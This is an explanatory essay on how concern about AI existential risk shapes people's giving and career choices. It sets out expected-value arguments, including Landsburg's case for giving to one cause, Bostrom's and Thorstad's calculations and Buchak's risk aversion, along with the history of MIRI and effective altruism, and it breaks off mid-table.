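# Changing Donations and Careers in Response to AI Existential Risk

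## What changes when someone decides that AI risk is urgent

Some people who come to believe that artificial intelligence could soon kill everyone, or leave humanity permanently under the control of machines, change their donations or careers. A few stop giving to every other cause, and others leave their profession for research or policy work meant to prevent the catastrophe. Many people accept much of the same reasoning but carry on as before. The practice of changing donations or careers because of AI risk grew up around one small American nonprofit in the 2000s. It spread through effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and reached a wider public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

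### The vocabulary

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. A pandemic that killed a third of humanity and left the rest to rebuild probably would not count. Philosophers have not agreed on an exact definition. Greaves (2023) surveyed rival definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* and asked whether the loss that matters is of potential or of expected value. AI safety is technical, policy and advocacy work meant to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI.

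An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated level, such as matching humans at nearly all cognitive work. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts his median for world-changing AI at 2038, with an 80% interval that runs from 3 to 100 years away. In conversation, people reduce this distribution to one number. Someone with "a two-year timeline" for artificial general intelligence (AGI) most likely means that their median is two years away, according to the short note *What do you mean by a two-year AGI timeline*. The average would not work, because it is infinite for anyone who gives some probability to AGI never arriving.

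A timeline update is a change in that distribution, usually towards earlier dates. In *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*, the blogger Raemon (2018) described moving within two years from a vague "25-100 years" to thinking that ten years was plausible and thirty quite likely.

Cause areas are the broad problems that donors and workers choose between. According to *Doing Prioritization Better*, as of 2025 most effective altruist organisations worked with three: global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks, which include AI.

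80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, popularized several of the remaining terms. Expected value is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. 80,000 Hours' *Expected value* gives the example of a rescue effort with a 10% chance of saving 100 people, which has an expected value of ten lives. Marginal value is the good that the next dollar or worker does, as opposed to the average one. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example of mass immunisation of children, which works extremely well, but governments and large foundations already pay for it, so the next donor may achieve little.

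Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the gift or the worker. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* describes a fundraiser who raises £1,000 that donors would otherwise have given to another charity. The fundraiser has done good only if their charity uses the money better than the other one would have.

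80,000 Hours' *Career capital* page defines career capital as the skills, connections, credentials and financial resources that help someone have a bigger impact later. A civil servant who spends three years learning how a ministry drafts regulations is building career capital. Direct work means working on the problem itself, and a programmer who leaves a bank to test AI models for dangerous behaviour is doing it. A colleague who stays at the bank and donates part of their salary is "earning to give".

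### Likely, near, and open to influence

The claim that AI risk is urgent usually combines the beliefs that a catastrophe is likely, that it would come soon, and that one more dollar or one more worker would make it less likely. The third belief is the most directly relevant to a donation or a job. People who hold the first two often take it for granted, but it does not follow from them.

Ana, a hypothetical donor, has $5,000 to give. She believes there is a 20% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people within ten years. She also knows of a malaria charity that, in this example, saves one life for $5,000. To choose between AI safety and the malaria charity, she needs to estimate how much her gift would reduce the risk, as well as how large the risk is. If her gift lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in eight billion, it saves one life in expectation, the same as giving to the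 malaria charity. But if she thinks the AI safety groups she could fund are short of good ideas rather than money, she might put the reduction at one in a hundred billion. Her gift would then save 0.08 of a life in expectation, and giving to the malaria charity would save about twelve times as many lives.

Ben, by contrast, thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 2% and the danger is forty years off, but he knows a research group that cannot pay a promising applicant. He estimates that giving the group $5,000 would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion, which would save eight lives in expectation. Ben therefore has a much better reason than Ana to move his money, even though he is far less frightened.

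A donation can't reduce the risk by more than the full 20%. The sums above count only the eight billion people alive today. Counting future generations as well would multiply both AI figures, perhaps enormously, and a large enough multiplier would persuade Ana too. But if she thought her gift was as likely to speed AI up as to make it safer, she might put the expected reduction in risk at zero, and multiplying zero by any number of future people would still give zero. She could then fully accept that catastrophe is probable and close, yet have no reason to move any of her donations.

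80,000 Hours splits the missing number into parts that are easier to guess at:

- scale: the good done by solving the problem, or a given percentage of it
- solvability: the percentage of the problem solved for each percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness: the percentage increase in resources that one extra person or dollar represents

Multiplying the three cancels the intermediate units and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. Suppose that solving a problem outright would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, that 1,000 people work on it, and that doubling their number would solve 1% of it. The doubling then removes 0.1 of a percentage point of risk, or 0.0001 of a point per newcomer. If doubling the workforce would solve only 0.01% of the problem, each newcomer achieves a hundred times less, although the danger is just as large. These inputs are made up,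 and the organisation calls the absolute figures from its own scoring system "extremely approximate" and prefers to use the scores for comparing problems. It gives ageing as an example of a huge and neglected problem that may still be a poor choice. Ageing accounts for almost two thirds of global ill health, but many scientists think it is very hard to do anything about.

The formula has no separate term for how soon the risk arrives, but timing affects the other terms and can raise or lower the value of a contribution. A training programme that produces its first researchers in six years is useless if the decisive events come in three. But a short deadline also leaves less time for other people to start working on the problem, which makes each early contribution count for more.

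Someone who thinks a risk is less solvable may want humanity to put far more effort into it, yet doubt that they should work on it themselves. *In some cases if a problem is harder humanity should invest*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two people who disagree about how hard some risk is to prevent. Person A thinks each additional worker is very useful, but that a hundred would finish the job and any more would be redundant. Person B thinks each additional worker is only a tenth as useful, but that the job might absorb a million. B therefore wants humanity to invest about ten thousand times as much as A does, but has less reason than A to join if everyone else stays where they are.

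Both of these people are more certain than anyone can be about AI. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* argues that when nobody knows how much effort a problem needs, a single contribution is less likely to determine whether it gets solved. Someone who treats a best guess of the difficulty as known will therefore overestimate the value of joining in.

Leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, became more worried about AI while losing confidence in the research their donors were funding. MIRI spent most of two decades trying to work out how to make smarter-than-human AI share human values. According to MIRI's own history, its leaders grew more worried in 2017 that such AI might arrive fairly soon, and by 2020 they had become pessimistic that their research, or the field's, would succeed in time. A donor who shared their fear in 2020 could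 not have told from that fear alone what to fund. MIRI now focuses on persuading governments and the public to halt AI development.

### What people decide

The mildest change a donor can make is to raise AI risk's share of their donations, say from a fifth to a half, and leave the rest where it was. Dividing donations between cause areas or charities is called splitting, and putting the whole donation budget into one cause area is called exclusive giving. A donor can also keep giving to the same causes but give sooner, donating savings now that they would otherwise have given over thirty years or left in a will. The case for giving sooner depends far more on the timeline than on the total level of risk, because the donor is comparing a dollar given this year with a dollar given in 2040.

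Work offers more options, and most of them are harder to reverse. Someone may retrain, giving up years of possible impact to build career capital. Views on how AI timelines should affect that choice differ even within 80,000 Hours. Its *Our new series on building skills* (2024) said that whether to take a doctorate in machine learning does not depend much on one's AI timeline, and that most young people should put career capital first. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, said in an interview for Vox's *How to make the most important choice of your life* (2026) that nearer and less predictable change favours shorter plans over ten years of training, and that starting medical school looked much riskier than it once did. The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because a doctorate in machine learning is useful in the field that is changing, but the emphasis has moved towards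 shorter plans.

A cheaper way to retrain is to live on savings while learning the field. In conversations that Raemon wrote up, Andrew Critch, a researcher who founded a nonprofit for existential-risk work, said that anyone with enough savings to live comfortably for three years should quit their job, study the AI landscape full-time and find something useful to do. Raemon had asked him where to donate. Critch's answer implies that the savings would be better spent on the donor's own ability to help, so decisions about giving and work can compete for the same money.

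Someone may also take a safety job directly, and it need not be in research. 80,000 Hours estimates that an assistant who saves a researcher 10% of their time has about 10% of the researcher's impact. The difference someone makes by taking a job depends on how they compare with whoever would have filled it otherwise.

When an engineer resigns from an AI company because they think the work brings danger closer, the company loses only the difference between their work and that of the person it hires next, which may be large or trivial. The full effect of resigning also includes whatever the engineer goes on to do. Another engineer may hold identical views about the risk but stay, betting that they can push the company toward caution from inside.

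Many people change neither their donations nor their careers. Some doubt the danger. Others, like Ana, see nothing that their money or labour would improve. Still others have children, debts or promises that come first. 80,000 Hours relies on expected value but thinks people are mistaken to maximise it at the expense of everything else they care about. An observer who sees only that someone's donations and job title haven't changed can't tell which of these reasons applies.

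### Where the practice came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in July 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to hasten smarter-than-human AI. Over the next three years Yudkowsky came to think that such AI would not automatically act in humanity's interest, and the institute turned to that problem. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute started accepting donations in April 2001, appointed a volunteer coordinator in September 2002 and announced a mailing list for volunteers the following month. In the winter of 2005–06 the investor Peter Thiel led a drive that matched donations up to $100,000. Some readers of Yudkowsky's essays, and of the LessWrong site that grew out of them, became donors or staff.

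Effective altruism began separately, with a focus on global poverty. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to get people to give a large part of their income to help people in the poorest countries; it now has more than 10,000 members. The two groups grew closer in the early 2010s, when MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser built up its links with effective altruists. Small donors were still important to MIRI then. Soares (2015), Muehlhauser's successor, reported that the summer fundraiser had raised $631,957, more than any previous MIRI fundraiser, from 263 people who gave about $2,400 each on average. Within a few years, grants from one foundation, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), had reduced small donors' share of MIRI's funding. By July 2022 the foundation had given MIRI over $14.7 million, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry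 on the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, about 23 times what that summer fundraiser had raised.

MIRI says ChatGPT's success set off a much wider discussion of extinction risk in 2023. 80,000 Hours had long advised people across many cause areas. It now calls risks from advanced AI "likely the most pressing issue we face" and says it has supported over 1,000 people in shifting their careers towards work on them.

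### What each kind of evidence can show

That last figure is an administrative record, a count that an organisation keeps of its own grants, donors, applicants or hires. Such records are good evidence of what happened and on what scale, but they rarely include people's motives. They also don't show what would have happened otherwise, and some of those 1,000 people would presumably have changed careers without any advice.

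Personal accounts are useful for understanding motives. A donor who writes about a change of mind can explain which arguments persuaded them, in what order, and what they gave up. But people choose whether to publish, and someone who read the same arguments and changed nothing has little to write about, so these accounts cannot show how common the change is. A survey can estimate how many people in a group hold a view or report a change, but the estimate is only as good as the sample, and it is easier for respondents to say they would give differently than to do it.

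Experiments provide better evidence about causes, because a researcher who randomly assigns some people to read about AI risk and others to read something else can attribute a later difference in their choices to the reading. But the choices tend to be hypothetical or small, and someone who redirects a $10 bonus may not change careers. Finally, arguments can establish what follows from a set of premises, as the arithmetic did for Ana and Ben, but this kind of argument couldn't establish whether one in a billion was the right number to use.

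## The argument for giving everything to existential-risk reduction

The case for giving everything to existential-risk reduction has two steps, and many people accept only one of them. The first is an economic argument that a small donor who cares only about results should give to a single cause. The second is an estimate that the next dollar does the most good when spent on reducing existential risk, particularly from AI.

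### Why a small donor should pick one cause

In *Giving your all*, an article for the online magazine Slate, the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) told readers to stop dividing their donations. He considered a donor who gives to both CARE, an anti-poverty charity, and the American Cancer Society. If the donor gives $100 to CARE first, they have judged that CARE will do more good with it. The problem CARE works on is so large that $100 leaves it practically unchanged, so the same judgment should hold for the next $100. Landsburg didn't accept ignorance as a reason to hedge, because the donor's best guess is the same after the first gift as before it.

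The mathematics takes a few lines. Suppose three causes already receive a, b and c dollars a year, and the total good done is

G = f(a) + g(b) + h(c)

where each function gives the good that one cause does at a given level of funding. A donor adds x, y and z dollars to the three causes, and x + y + z is the donor's whole budget. If those sums are small next to a, b and c, total good rises by about

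f′(a)·x + g′(b)·y + h′(c)·z

The slope f′(a) is the first cause's marginal value at its present funding. Say the three slopes are 5, 3 and 2 units per dollar. Moving a dollar from the second cause to the first gains 2 units, and the last dollar moved gains as much as the first one did, so the donor should go on until the second cause gets nothing. The same goes for the third. (Landsburg's own version lets the value of one cause depend on the funding of another. The answer is the same, because a small gift barely changes those interactions either.)

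A gift is small enough to go entirely to the best cause if, after it arrives, an extra dollar still does more good there than at the runner-up. If the good a cause does grows with the logarithm of its funding, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to that funding. Adding $10,000 to a cause with $100 million then lowers the value of an extra dollar by 0.01%, so the donor should split the gift only if the runner-up was within 0.01% to begin with. Adding $10,000 to a project with $50,000 lowers it by 17%, so splitting can easily be right. Unless you are both very rich and very generous, your gift won't turn the world's most important cause into its second most important (Econlib 2008).

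*The one charity theorem*, an informal proof of the same result, adds an exception for cases where the value of a donation jumps at a funding threshold. If two charities each need a known small sum to reach some goal, it can be best to give each of them that sum. But donors rarely know how much everyone else will give, and that uncertainty smooths out the jump in expected value. The proof also allows for charities that are too small for the result to hold individually, though it still holds for the class they belong to. A donor could sensibly split $10,000 among four tiny AI safety projects and have no reason to give anything to cancer research. This counts as exclusive giving because all four projects belong to one cause area.

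Many people resist giving everything to one cause because they have learned to diversify their savings. Investors diversify because they care about one household's wealth, and losing half of it hurts more than gaining the same amount helps, so they accept a lower average return to avoid ruin. A small donor's gift is added to what everyone else gives, and the last life it saves matters as much as the first. If the charity fails, the donor's money has done no good, but nobody's whole welfare depended on that gift. The economics writer Tim Harford, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Should we diversify our charitable giving?*, pointed out that investors hold both Google and Exxon shares for their own benefit, not to help both companies.

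The economist Tyler Cowen objected in the same post that the best project is probably only a little better than the next. He also thought that poor people who didn't know which group they would end up in would prefer donors to spread their gifts, as a kind of insurance. The insurance argument seems right for a foundation that supplies most of the help a group receives. It is weak for a $10,000 donor, because a poor person's chance of getting help depends on total funding, which hardly changes when one such donor gives to one group instead of two.

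Landsburg offered a thought experiment for people who still wanted to split their donations between charities. If he were about to give $100 to CARE, few readers would respond by giving to the American Cancer Society instead. But his $100 buys exactly what theirs does, so their own gift to CARE shouldn't make them switch charities the next day either. He concluded that people who split are partly buying satisfaction for themselves.

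The journalist Felix Salmon replied in *On giving to charity* that the giving budget isn't fixed. He said his donations to public radio compete with rent and morning coffee as much as with starving children. He also imagined a donor who gives $1,000 to cancer research in January and then hears of a terrible earthquake in Honduras. Landsburg's rule can handle this case, because the earthquake changes where an extra dollar does the most good, and any further dollar should go to Honduras. But Salmon is right about the budget. Exclusive giving beats splitting only if the money withheld from other charities goes to the chosen one, and a donor who drops public radio and spends the $50 on dinner has done nothing for starving children.

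Uncertainty about whether a cause will succeed doesn't justify splitting donations either, at least for someone who decides by expected value. Suppose a donor has $10,000 and two options. Option A is certain to do 10 units of good per $1,000. Option B either works for every dollar or fails for every dollar, with a 10% chance of doing 200 units of good per $1,000 and a 90% chance of doing none.

| Gift | If B works (10%) | If B fails (90%) | Expected units |
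|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Half to each | 1,050 | 50 | 150 |
| All to B | 2,000 | 0 | 200 |

Each $1,000 moved from A to B gives up 10 certain units and gains 20 expected ones, so the donor should move all of it and accept a 90% chance of achieving nothing. If B had only a 4% chance of working, it would be worth 8 expected units per $1,000, and everything should go to A. A donor who is unsure of the 10% and thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 2% or 18% should still use 10%, the average of the two. Donors who are averse to risk, or unsure which moral theory is right, have other reasons to split their donations, which the next section covers.

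### From one cause to AI

None of this favours AI safety over cancer research. That requires a claim about how much good an additional donation does in each field, and Nick Bostrom made the best-known one in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years. With lifespans of a hundred years, that makes 10 quadrillion lives (10^16). Extinction would prevent all of them, so cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom called this scenario conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

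In this report's running example, $1 billion spent on AI safety cuts the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. That reduction is a made-up number, and most of what follows concerns how much depends on it. By Bostrom's count, the spending would save a trillion lives in expectation, at a tenth of a cent each. Even if the true reduction were a million times smaller, each life would cost only $1,000.

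Bostrom's argument assumes that a happy life that never begins is a loss comparable to a death, and many people don't believe that. They can count only the eight billion people alive now. One ten-thousandth of that is 800,000 expected lives, which the same $1 billion would save at $1,250 each.

For comparison, GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, has four recommendations from the charity evaluator GiveWell, with average costs per life saved for 2022–2024. Vitamin A supplements cost $3,500, preventive malaria medicine $4,000, cash incentives for childhood vaccination $4,500, and mosquito nets $5,500. On the assumed numbers, then, AI safety is about three to four times as good a buy, without a single future person in the calculation. If the risk reduction is ten times smaller, the ranking flips:

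| Cut in extinction risk per $1 billion | Expected lives saved, among people alive now | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8,000,000 | $125 |
| 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 0.003 percentage points | 240,000 | about $4,200 |
| 0.001 percentage points | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.0001 percentage points | 8,000 | $125,000 |

The break-even point lies between 0.0023 and 0.0036 percentage points per $1 billion, depending on which GiveWell charity is the alternative. The starting assumption is only about three or four times higher. By Landsburg's reasoning, a donor should give everything to AI safety if their estimate is just above the break-even point and nothing if it is just below.

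Two adjustments would change this comparison only modestly. A child saved from malaria may later die in an AI catastrophe, but a 20% chance of catastrophe lowers the value of saving that child by at most a fifth. The table also treats all lives as equal, although malaria kills mostly children under five and extinction would kill people of every age. Counting years of life instead would favor the malaria charities, probably by less than a factor of two.

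A third adjustment could matter more. Landsburg's rule uses the value of the next dollar, but $1,250 is an average over a billion dollars. GiveWell (2021) gives an example of how the two can differ. The first $1 million for nets goes where malaria is worst and saves a life for every $5,000. The next $2 million goes to places with less malaria and saves a life for every $8,000. The average is about $6,700 a life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000. Similarly, a new donor to AI safety could pay well above the average if the best projects are already funded, or well below it if good projects are still waiting for money.

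A cost of $12,500 per life would still be good value for a government. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, David Thorstad (2023) notes that many governments value a single year of life at tens of thousands of dollars. This helps explain why the case for public spending on catastrophe prevention is easier to make than the case for exclusive giving. A project can easily pass a government's cost-benefit test and still be a worse use of a donation than mosquito nets. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify government spending, with no appeal to future generations. They think that appeal goes too far, since it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today in return for tiny reductions in risk.

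### How anyone could know the risk reduction

GiveWell acknowledges that its figures are uncertain. It rounds them up to the nearest $500 because it doesn't believe its models are precise enough to distinguish programmes that differ by a few hundred dollars. But many studies have measured the effects of nets and malaria medicine, whereas no trial can test whether AI safety grants prevent extinction. Extinction can happen only once, so donors can't learn from repeated outcomes whether their grants reduce the risk.

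People instead multiply guesses. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, that better safety research could in principle prevent one in ten of those catastrophes, and that another $1 billion would raise the chance of finding the right methods in time by one percentage point. Multiplying 10% by 10% by 1% gives 0.01 percentage points, the figure assumed above. All three guesses look modest. Halving each of them cuts the product by a factor of eight, which raises the cost of saving a life to $10,000, and malaria donations then save more lives per dollar. Doubling each of them instead lowers the cost to about $156. Two reasonable people who differ by no more than a factor of four on any input can therefore reach costs that differ by a factor of 64, with the break-even point between them.

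Published figures don't settle whether AI safety passes this test. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a rough estimate of $200 trillion per world saved. Divided by eight billion people, that comes to $25,000 a life, five to seven times the price of GiveWell's options. She was talking about research to speed up the response to new pathogens, and meant the figure as a conservative bound on what money could do, so it doesn't show that AI safety fails. But assuming that $1 billion buys a reduction in risk of 0.01 percentage points is twenty times more optimistic than her estimate, so that assumption isn't cautious.

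Defenders of the argument can reply that wide uncertainty helps their case. A donor who gives equal weight to 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 percentage points should use the average, 0.037, which puts the cost of saving a life at about $340. The optimistic guess accounts for about 90% of that average, and the pessimistic guesses can't offset it because they can't go below zero.

Donations can also raise the risk. As in Ana's case, the money might speed up AI, or it might pay for a clumsy campaign that turns politicians against regulation. If $1 billion is equally likely to cut the risk by 0.01 points or to raise it by 0.008, the expected cut is 0.001, and giving to fight malaria again does more expected good. A donor who averages over the possible outcomes has to include the harmful ones, which are very easy to forget.

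The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt an earlier step in the argument. They expect advanced AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. In medicine, for example, AI might design drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years. If they are right, AI's effects will arrive more gradually than many of the people most worried about extinction expect, leaving more time to notice and respond to problems. That would lower both the chance of a sudden catastrophe and the value of rushing to prevent one.

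How much lower the estimate should be depends on how strongly a donor agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor. In the extreme case, the gift achieves nothing if they are right and the full 0.01 points if they are wrong. A donor who thinks they have an 80% chance of being right should then use 0.002 points, which makes the cost of saving a life $6,250, slightly worse than nets. At 50%, the cost is $2,500, and AI safety is still cheaper than nets. So a donor can think Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right and still have a reason to give everything to AI safety.

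A direct reply is that institutions slow down only what needs their approval, such as a hospital's use of a new tool. An AI system that breaks into a power grid doesn't need the operator to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept some of this, because they want more money for protecting critical infrastructure and for helping society recover when defences fail. They call resilience the most neglected part of the response to AI. A donor who agrees with them might keep giving to reduce AI risks but fund different work.

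### How much future there is to save

Thorstad objects to Bostrom's version of the argument. He grants, for the sake of argument, that future people count fully and that expected value is the right guide, but he disputes the calculations.

Bostrom multiplies a small cut in risk by 10 quadrillion lives, as though avoiding one catastrophe secured the next billion years. Humanity would have to survive each of the ten million centuries in that period. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of doing so, it would need to keep the risk per century down to about two in a million. Estimates for the present century are often as high as 15% or 20%. Thorstad points out that people today can reduce the risk in this century or the next few, but can do very little about the risk a million centuries from now. Bostrom's 10 quadrillion lives shrink to an expected 4 billion if the risk is a constant 20% per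 century, and to about a trillion if it is 0.1%.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses the same idea to argue that believing the risk is higher doesn't make prevention more valuable. If each century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same risk r, then getting through the present century is worth v/r in expectation. That is five centuries of human life at a 20% risk and a thousand centuries at 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century in both cases. At 20%, the cut is 2 percentage points, and 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. At 0.1%, it is 0.01 percentage points, and 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1. When the risk is higher, cutting it by a tenth removes more risk but protects a shorter expected future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

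If the cut is a fixed number of percentage points, as in the $1 billion example, it is worth less to a pessimist. A cut of 0.01 points is worth 200 times as much to someone who puts the risk at 0.1% per century as to someone who puts it at 20%. Assuming that later centuries will be better than earlier ones raises the value of a cut for everyone, but far more for optimists. Thorstad works out the case in which a century's value grows with the square of its distance from now. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 present-day centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and about 50,000 if it is 0.2%.

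This greatly weakens the claim that existential-risk reduction is astronomically better than everything else, but it need not change the donor's ranking. If there are ten billion lives per century and the risk stays at 20% per century, getting through this century is worth 50 billion lives, and cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth 5 million, at $200 each. That is far more than a tenth of a cent, but less than the cost per life at any charity on GiveWell's list. If the risk reduction is ten times smaller, the cost rises to $2,000 per life, which is still lower than the charities' costs. Malaria medicine costs the same per life only if the reduction is twenty times smaller than first assumed, and malaria nets only if it is about 28 times smaller.

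Thorstad also raises a demographic objection. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and he cites a projection by Michael Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if birth rates stay low. If we count only those future births, the $1 billion saves lives at about $330 to $500 each. If the risk reduction is ten times smaller, that becomes $3,300 to $5,000, almost exactly GiveWell's range. Thorstad leaves out digital minds here, and human birth rates will matter little to someone who expects trillions of them.

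Thorstad's corrections can reverse the ranking of existential-risk reduction above global health when the starting estimate is less generous. He reworked a well-known calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie about spending $250 billion to cut biological risks by 1%. Their most favourable model put the cost at between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad added a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes and assumed that the spending would help only in this century. The cost rose to between $250 and $1,000 per year of life saved, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

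The usual reply is that the risk won't stay at 20%, because humanity may be living through a short dangerous period, and if it survives, the risk will fall to almost nothing. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. He agrees that it could make reducing risk very valuable again, but only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is extremely low. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period. If the period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries of human life. If the period lasts twenty centuries, with the same later risk, the reduction is worth 3 centuries. If it lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1%, the reduction is worth only 1.6 centuries.

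Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect such a drop. Technology made the present dangerous, and there will be more of it later. Some writers hope that humanity will grow wiser or more united, but he reckons that even if the largest countries merged into one world state, it would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as they do now, and so at most twenty times their reason to care, which is far too little. Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model in which richer societies spend more and more on safety until the risk almost disappears. But in that model the danger comes from consumption, while people who worry about AI think it comes from technology.

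The argument for the hypothesis that is most relevant here is one Thorstad sets aside in a footnote, because he thought it needed more space than he had. Advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. Similarly, people who want AI to go well often think that the arrival of advanced AI is the main danger, and that if humanity survives it with well-behaved systems, those systems could help contain the other dangers.

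A donor doesn't need to be confident that the risk will fall after this century for that possibility to dominate the calculation. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to the risk falling to 0.01% per century once this century is over. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000 centuries in that case, or 1,000 after multiplying by 10%. The risk reduction she buys with $1 billion saves a billion expected lives, at $1 each, and AI safety would be more cost-effective than malaria nets even if the reduction were a thousand times smaller. Thorstad's scenario, in which the risk stays at 20% per century forever, adds almost nothing to the total, though she thinks it is nine times as likely. She is giving her whole budget to AI safety because of what might happen after this century in a scenario she thinks is probably false. Whether it is sensible to let a one-in-ten guess decide that much is a question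 about risk and uncertainty that Landsburg's derivation can't settle.

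## Arguments for splitting gifts under uncertainty

The case for giving everything to one cause assumes that the gift is too small to change how much good the next dollar does. It also assumes that the donor cares only about expected good, measures all of it on one scale, and has trustworthy estimates, and that it doesn't matter how many other people reason the same way. Someone who splits their gifts may reject any of these assumptions. It matters which one they reject, because several of the objections are reasons to give everything to a different cause rather than to split.

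In *Should we give to more than one charity?*, Snowden (2019) concluded that in simple cases a donor does the most expected good by giving to one charity. He accepted that real cases can have complications that favour splitting, even for donors who care only about expected good. But he thought the most persuasive of these reasons to split apply to large grant-making institutions and not to typical individual donors.

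### When a gift changes what the next dollar does

Diminishing returns are the least controversial reason to split, because Landsburg's argument against splitting assumed a small gift. In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, the philosopher Lara Buchak (2023) points out that even for a larger gift, the two charities have to do nearly equal good per dollar at the start. Suppose a donor has $5,000, and charity A does 10 units of good with the first $1,000 and 5% less with each further $1,000. If charity B does a steady 9.7 units per $1,000, the donor should give $1,000 to A and the rest to B. If B does only 8, everything should go to A, because even the fifth $1,000 does about 8.1 units at A.

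The same applies to a project that either succeeds or fails, if each extra dollar raises the chance of success by less than the one before. In a campaign for a single law, for example, the first lobbyist might add far more to the chance of success than the fifth.

Snowden also considered charities that make each other more useful, such as one that diagnoses a disease and one that cures it. Suppose a test and a treatment cost $50 each. If neither charity has any funding, spending $1,000 on only tests or only treatments cures nobody, but spending $500 on each cures ten people. Usually, though, one stage limits how many people are cured. If a thousand diagnosed patients are already waiting, the whole $1,000 should go to treatment, where it cures twenty. The donor should split only if the gift is large enough to treat everyone waiting.

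AI safety may have pairs like this. Researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour probably achieve more if someone else persuades governments to act on the results. But both groups belong to the same cause area, so funding both still counts as exclusive giving.

### Caution about the world and caution about one's own gift

Many people split their donations because they don't want to bet everything on something that might fail. They reject the assumption that donors should maximize expected value, and Buchak has developed a theory on which such caution can be rational.

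In Buchak's example, a donor has $200 for two charities, and every $100 given to a charity does either 1 or 2 units of good, depending on how effective that charity is. Each charity has an even chance of being the more effective kind, independently of the other, so every way of dividing the money has an expected value of 3 units. Buchak thinks the donor may still give better results less weight than their probability. One way to do this is to start with the value of the worst result and add each further improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well.

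Giving everything to one charity guarantees 2 units and has a one-half chance of 2 more, so it scores 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5. Splitting also guarantees 2 units, with a three-quarters chance of a third and a one-quarter chance of a fourth, so it scores 2 + 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 2.625. If one charity does well exactly when the other does badly, splitting gives 3 units for certain. A cautious donor would then split even if one of the charities were slightly worse.

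This calculation treats everything apart from the donor's gift as fixed. Buchak describes three situations in which a cautious donor might not split once the rest of the world is uncertain too:

- One of the charities insures against a danger that already exists.
- One charity has the higher expected value, and the world is already so uncertain that giving everything to it offers better odds of reaching any given level of total good.
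- Other donors already favour A over B by at least $200, so the donor can hedge everyone's bets by giving the whole $200 to B.

AI safety work is meant to insure against catastrophe. Suppose the world will be worth 100 units if it avoids catastrophe and nothing if it doesn't, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%. One gift would cut that chance by one percentage point, and another would add 1.25 units to the world's value if it survives. Each gift raises the world's expected value by 1 unit. Under the squaring rule, the world's score rises from 64 to 65.61 with the safety gift and to 64.8 with the other. A donor who is cautious about how the world turns out should therefore value the safety gift about twice as highly and put the whole budget into it.

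Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) note in *On the desire to make a difference* that this sort of caution can favour either side. For example, if the donor thinks a surviving civilisation might contain so much suffering that extinction would have been better, preventing extinction makes the worst outcome more likely.

Greaves and colleagues describe Mustafa, who has $1,000 and is considering two health charities. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. If he gives to only one, he has a 50% chance of achieving nothing. If he splits the money, and the two chances are independent, that chance falls to 25%. People who cite risk as a reason to avoid AI safety are usually more like Evie, the other donor. She thinks that reducing extinction risk has the highest expected value, but that her own $1,000 has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of preventing extinction.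 She is tempted to give instead to a health charity that will probably do a modest amount of good.

Both are averse to risk in the difference they make, which is not the same as being averse to risk in how the world turns out. Greaves and colleagues use a coin toss to show how much the two can differ. In the version below, if the donor does nothing, the world will be worth 10 units on heads and 0 on tails.

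| Choice | World if heads | World if tails | Donor's contribution if heads | Donor's contribution if tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 22 | 0 | 22 |

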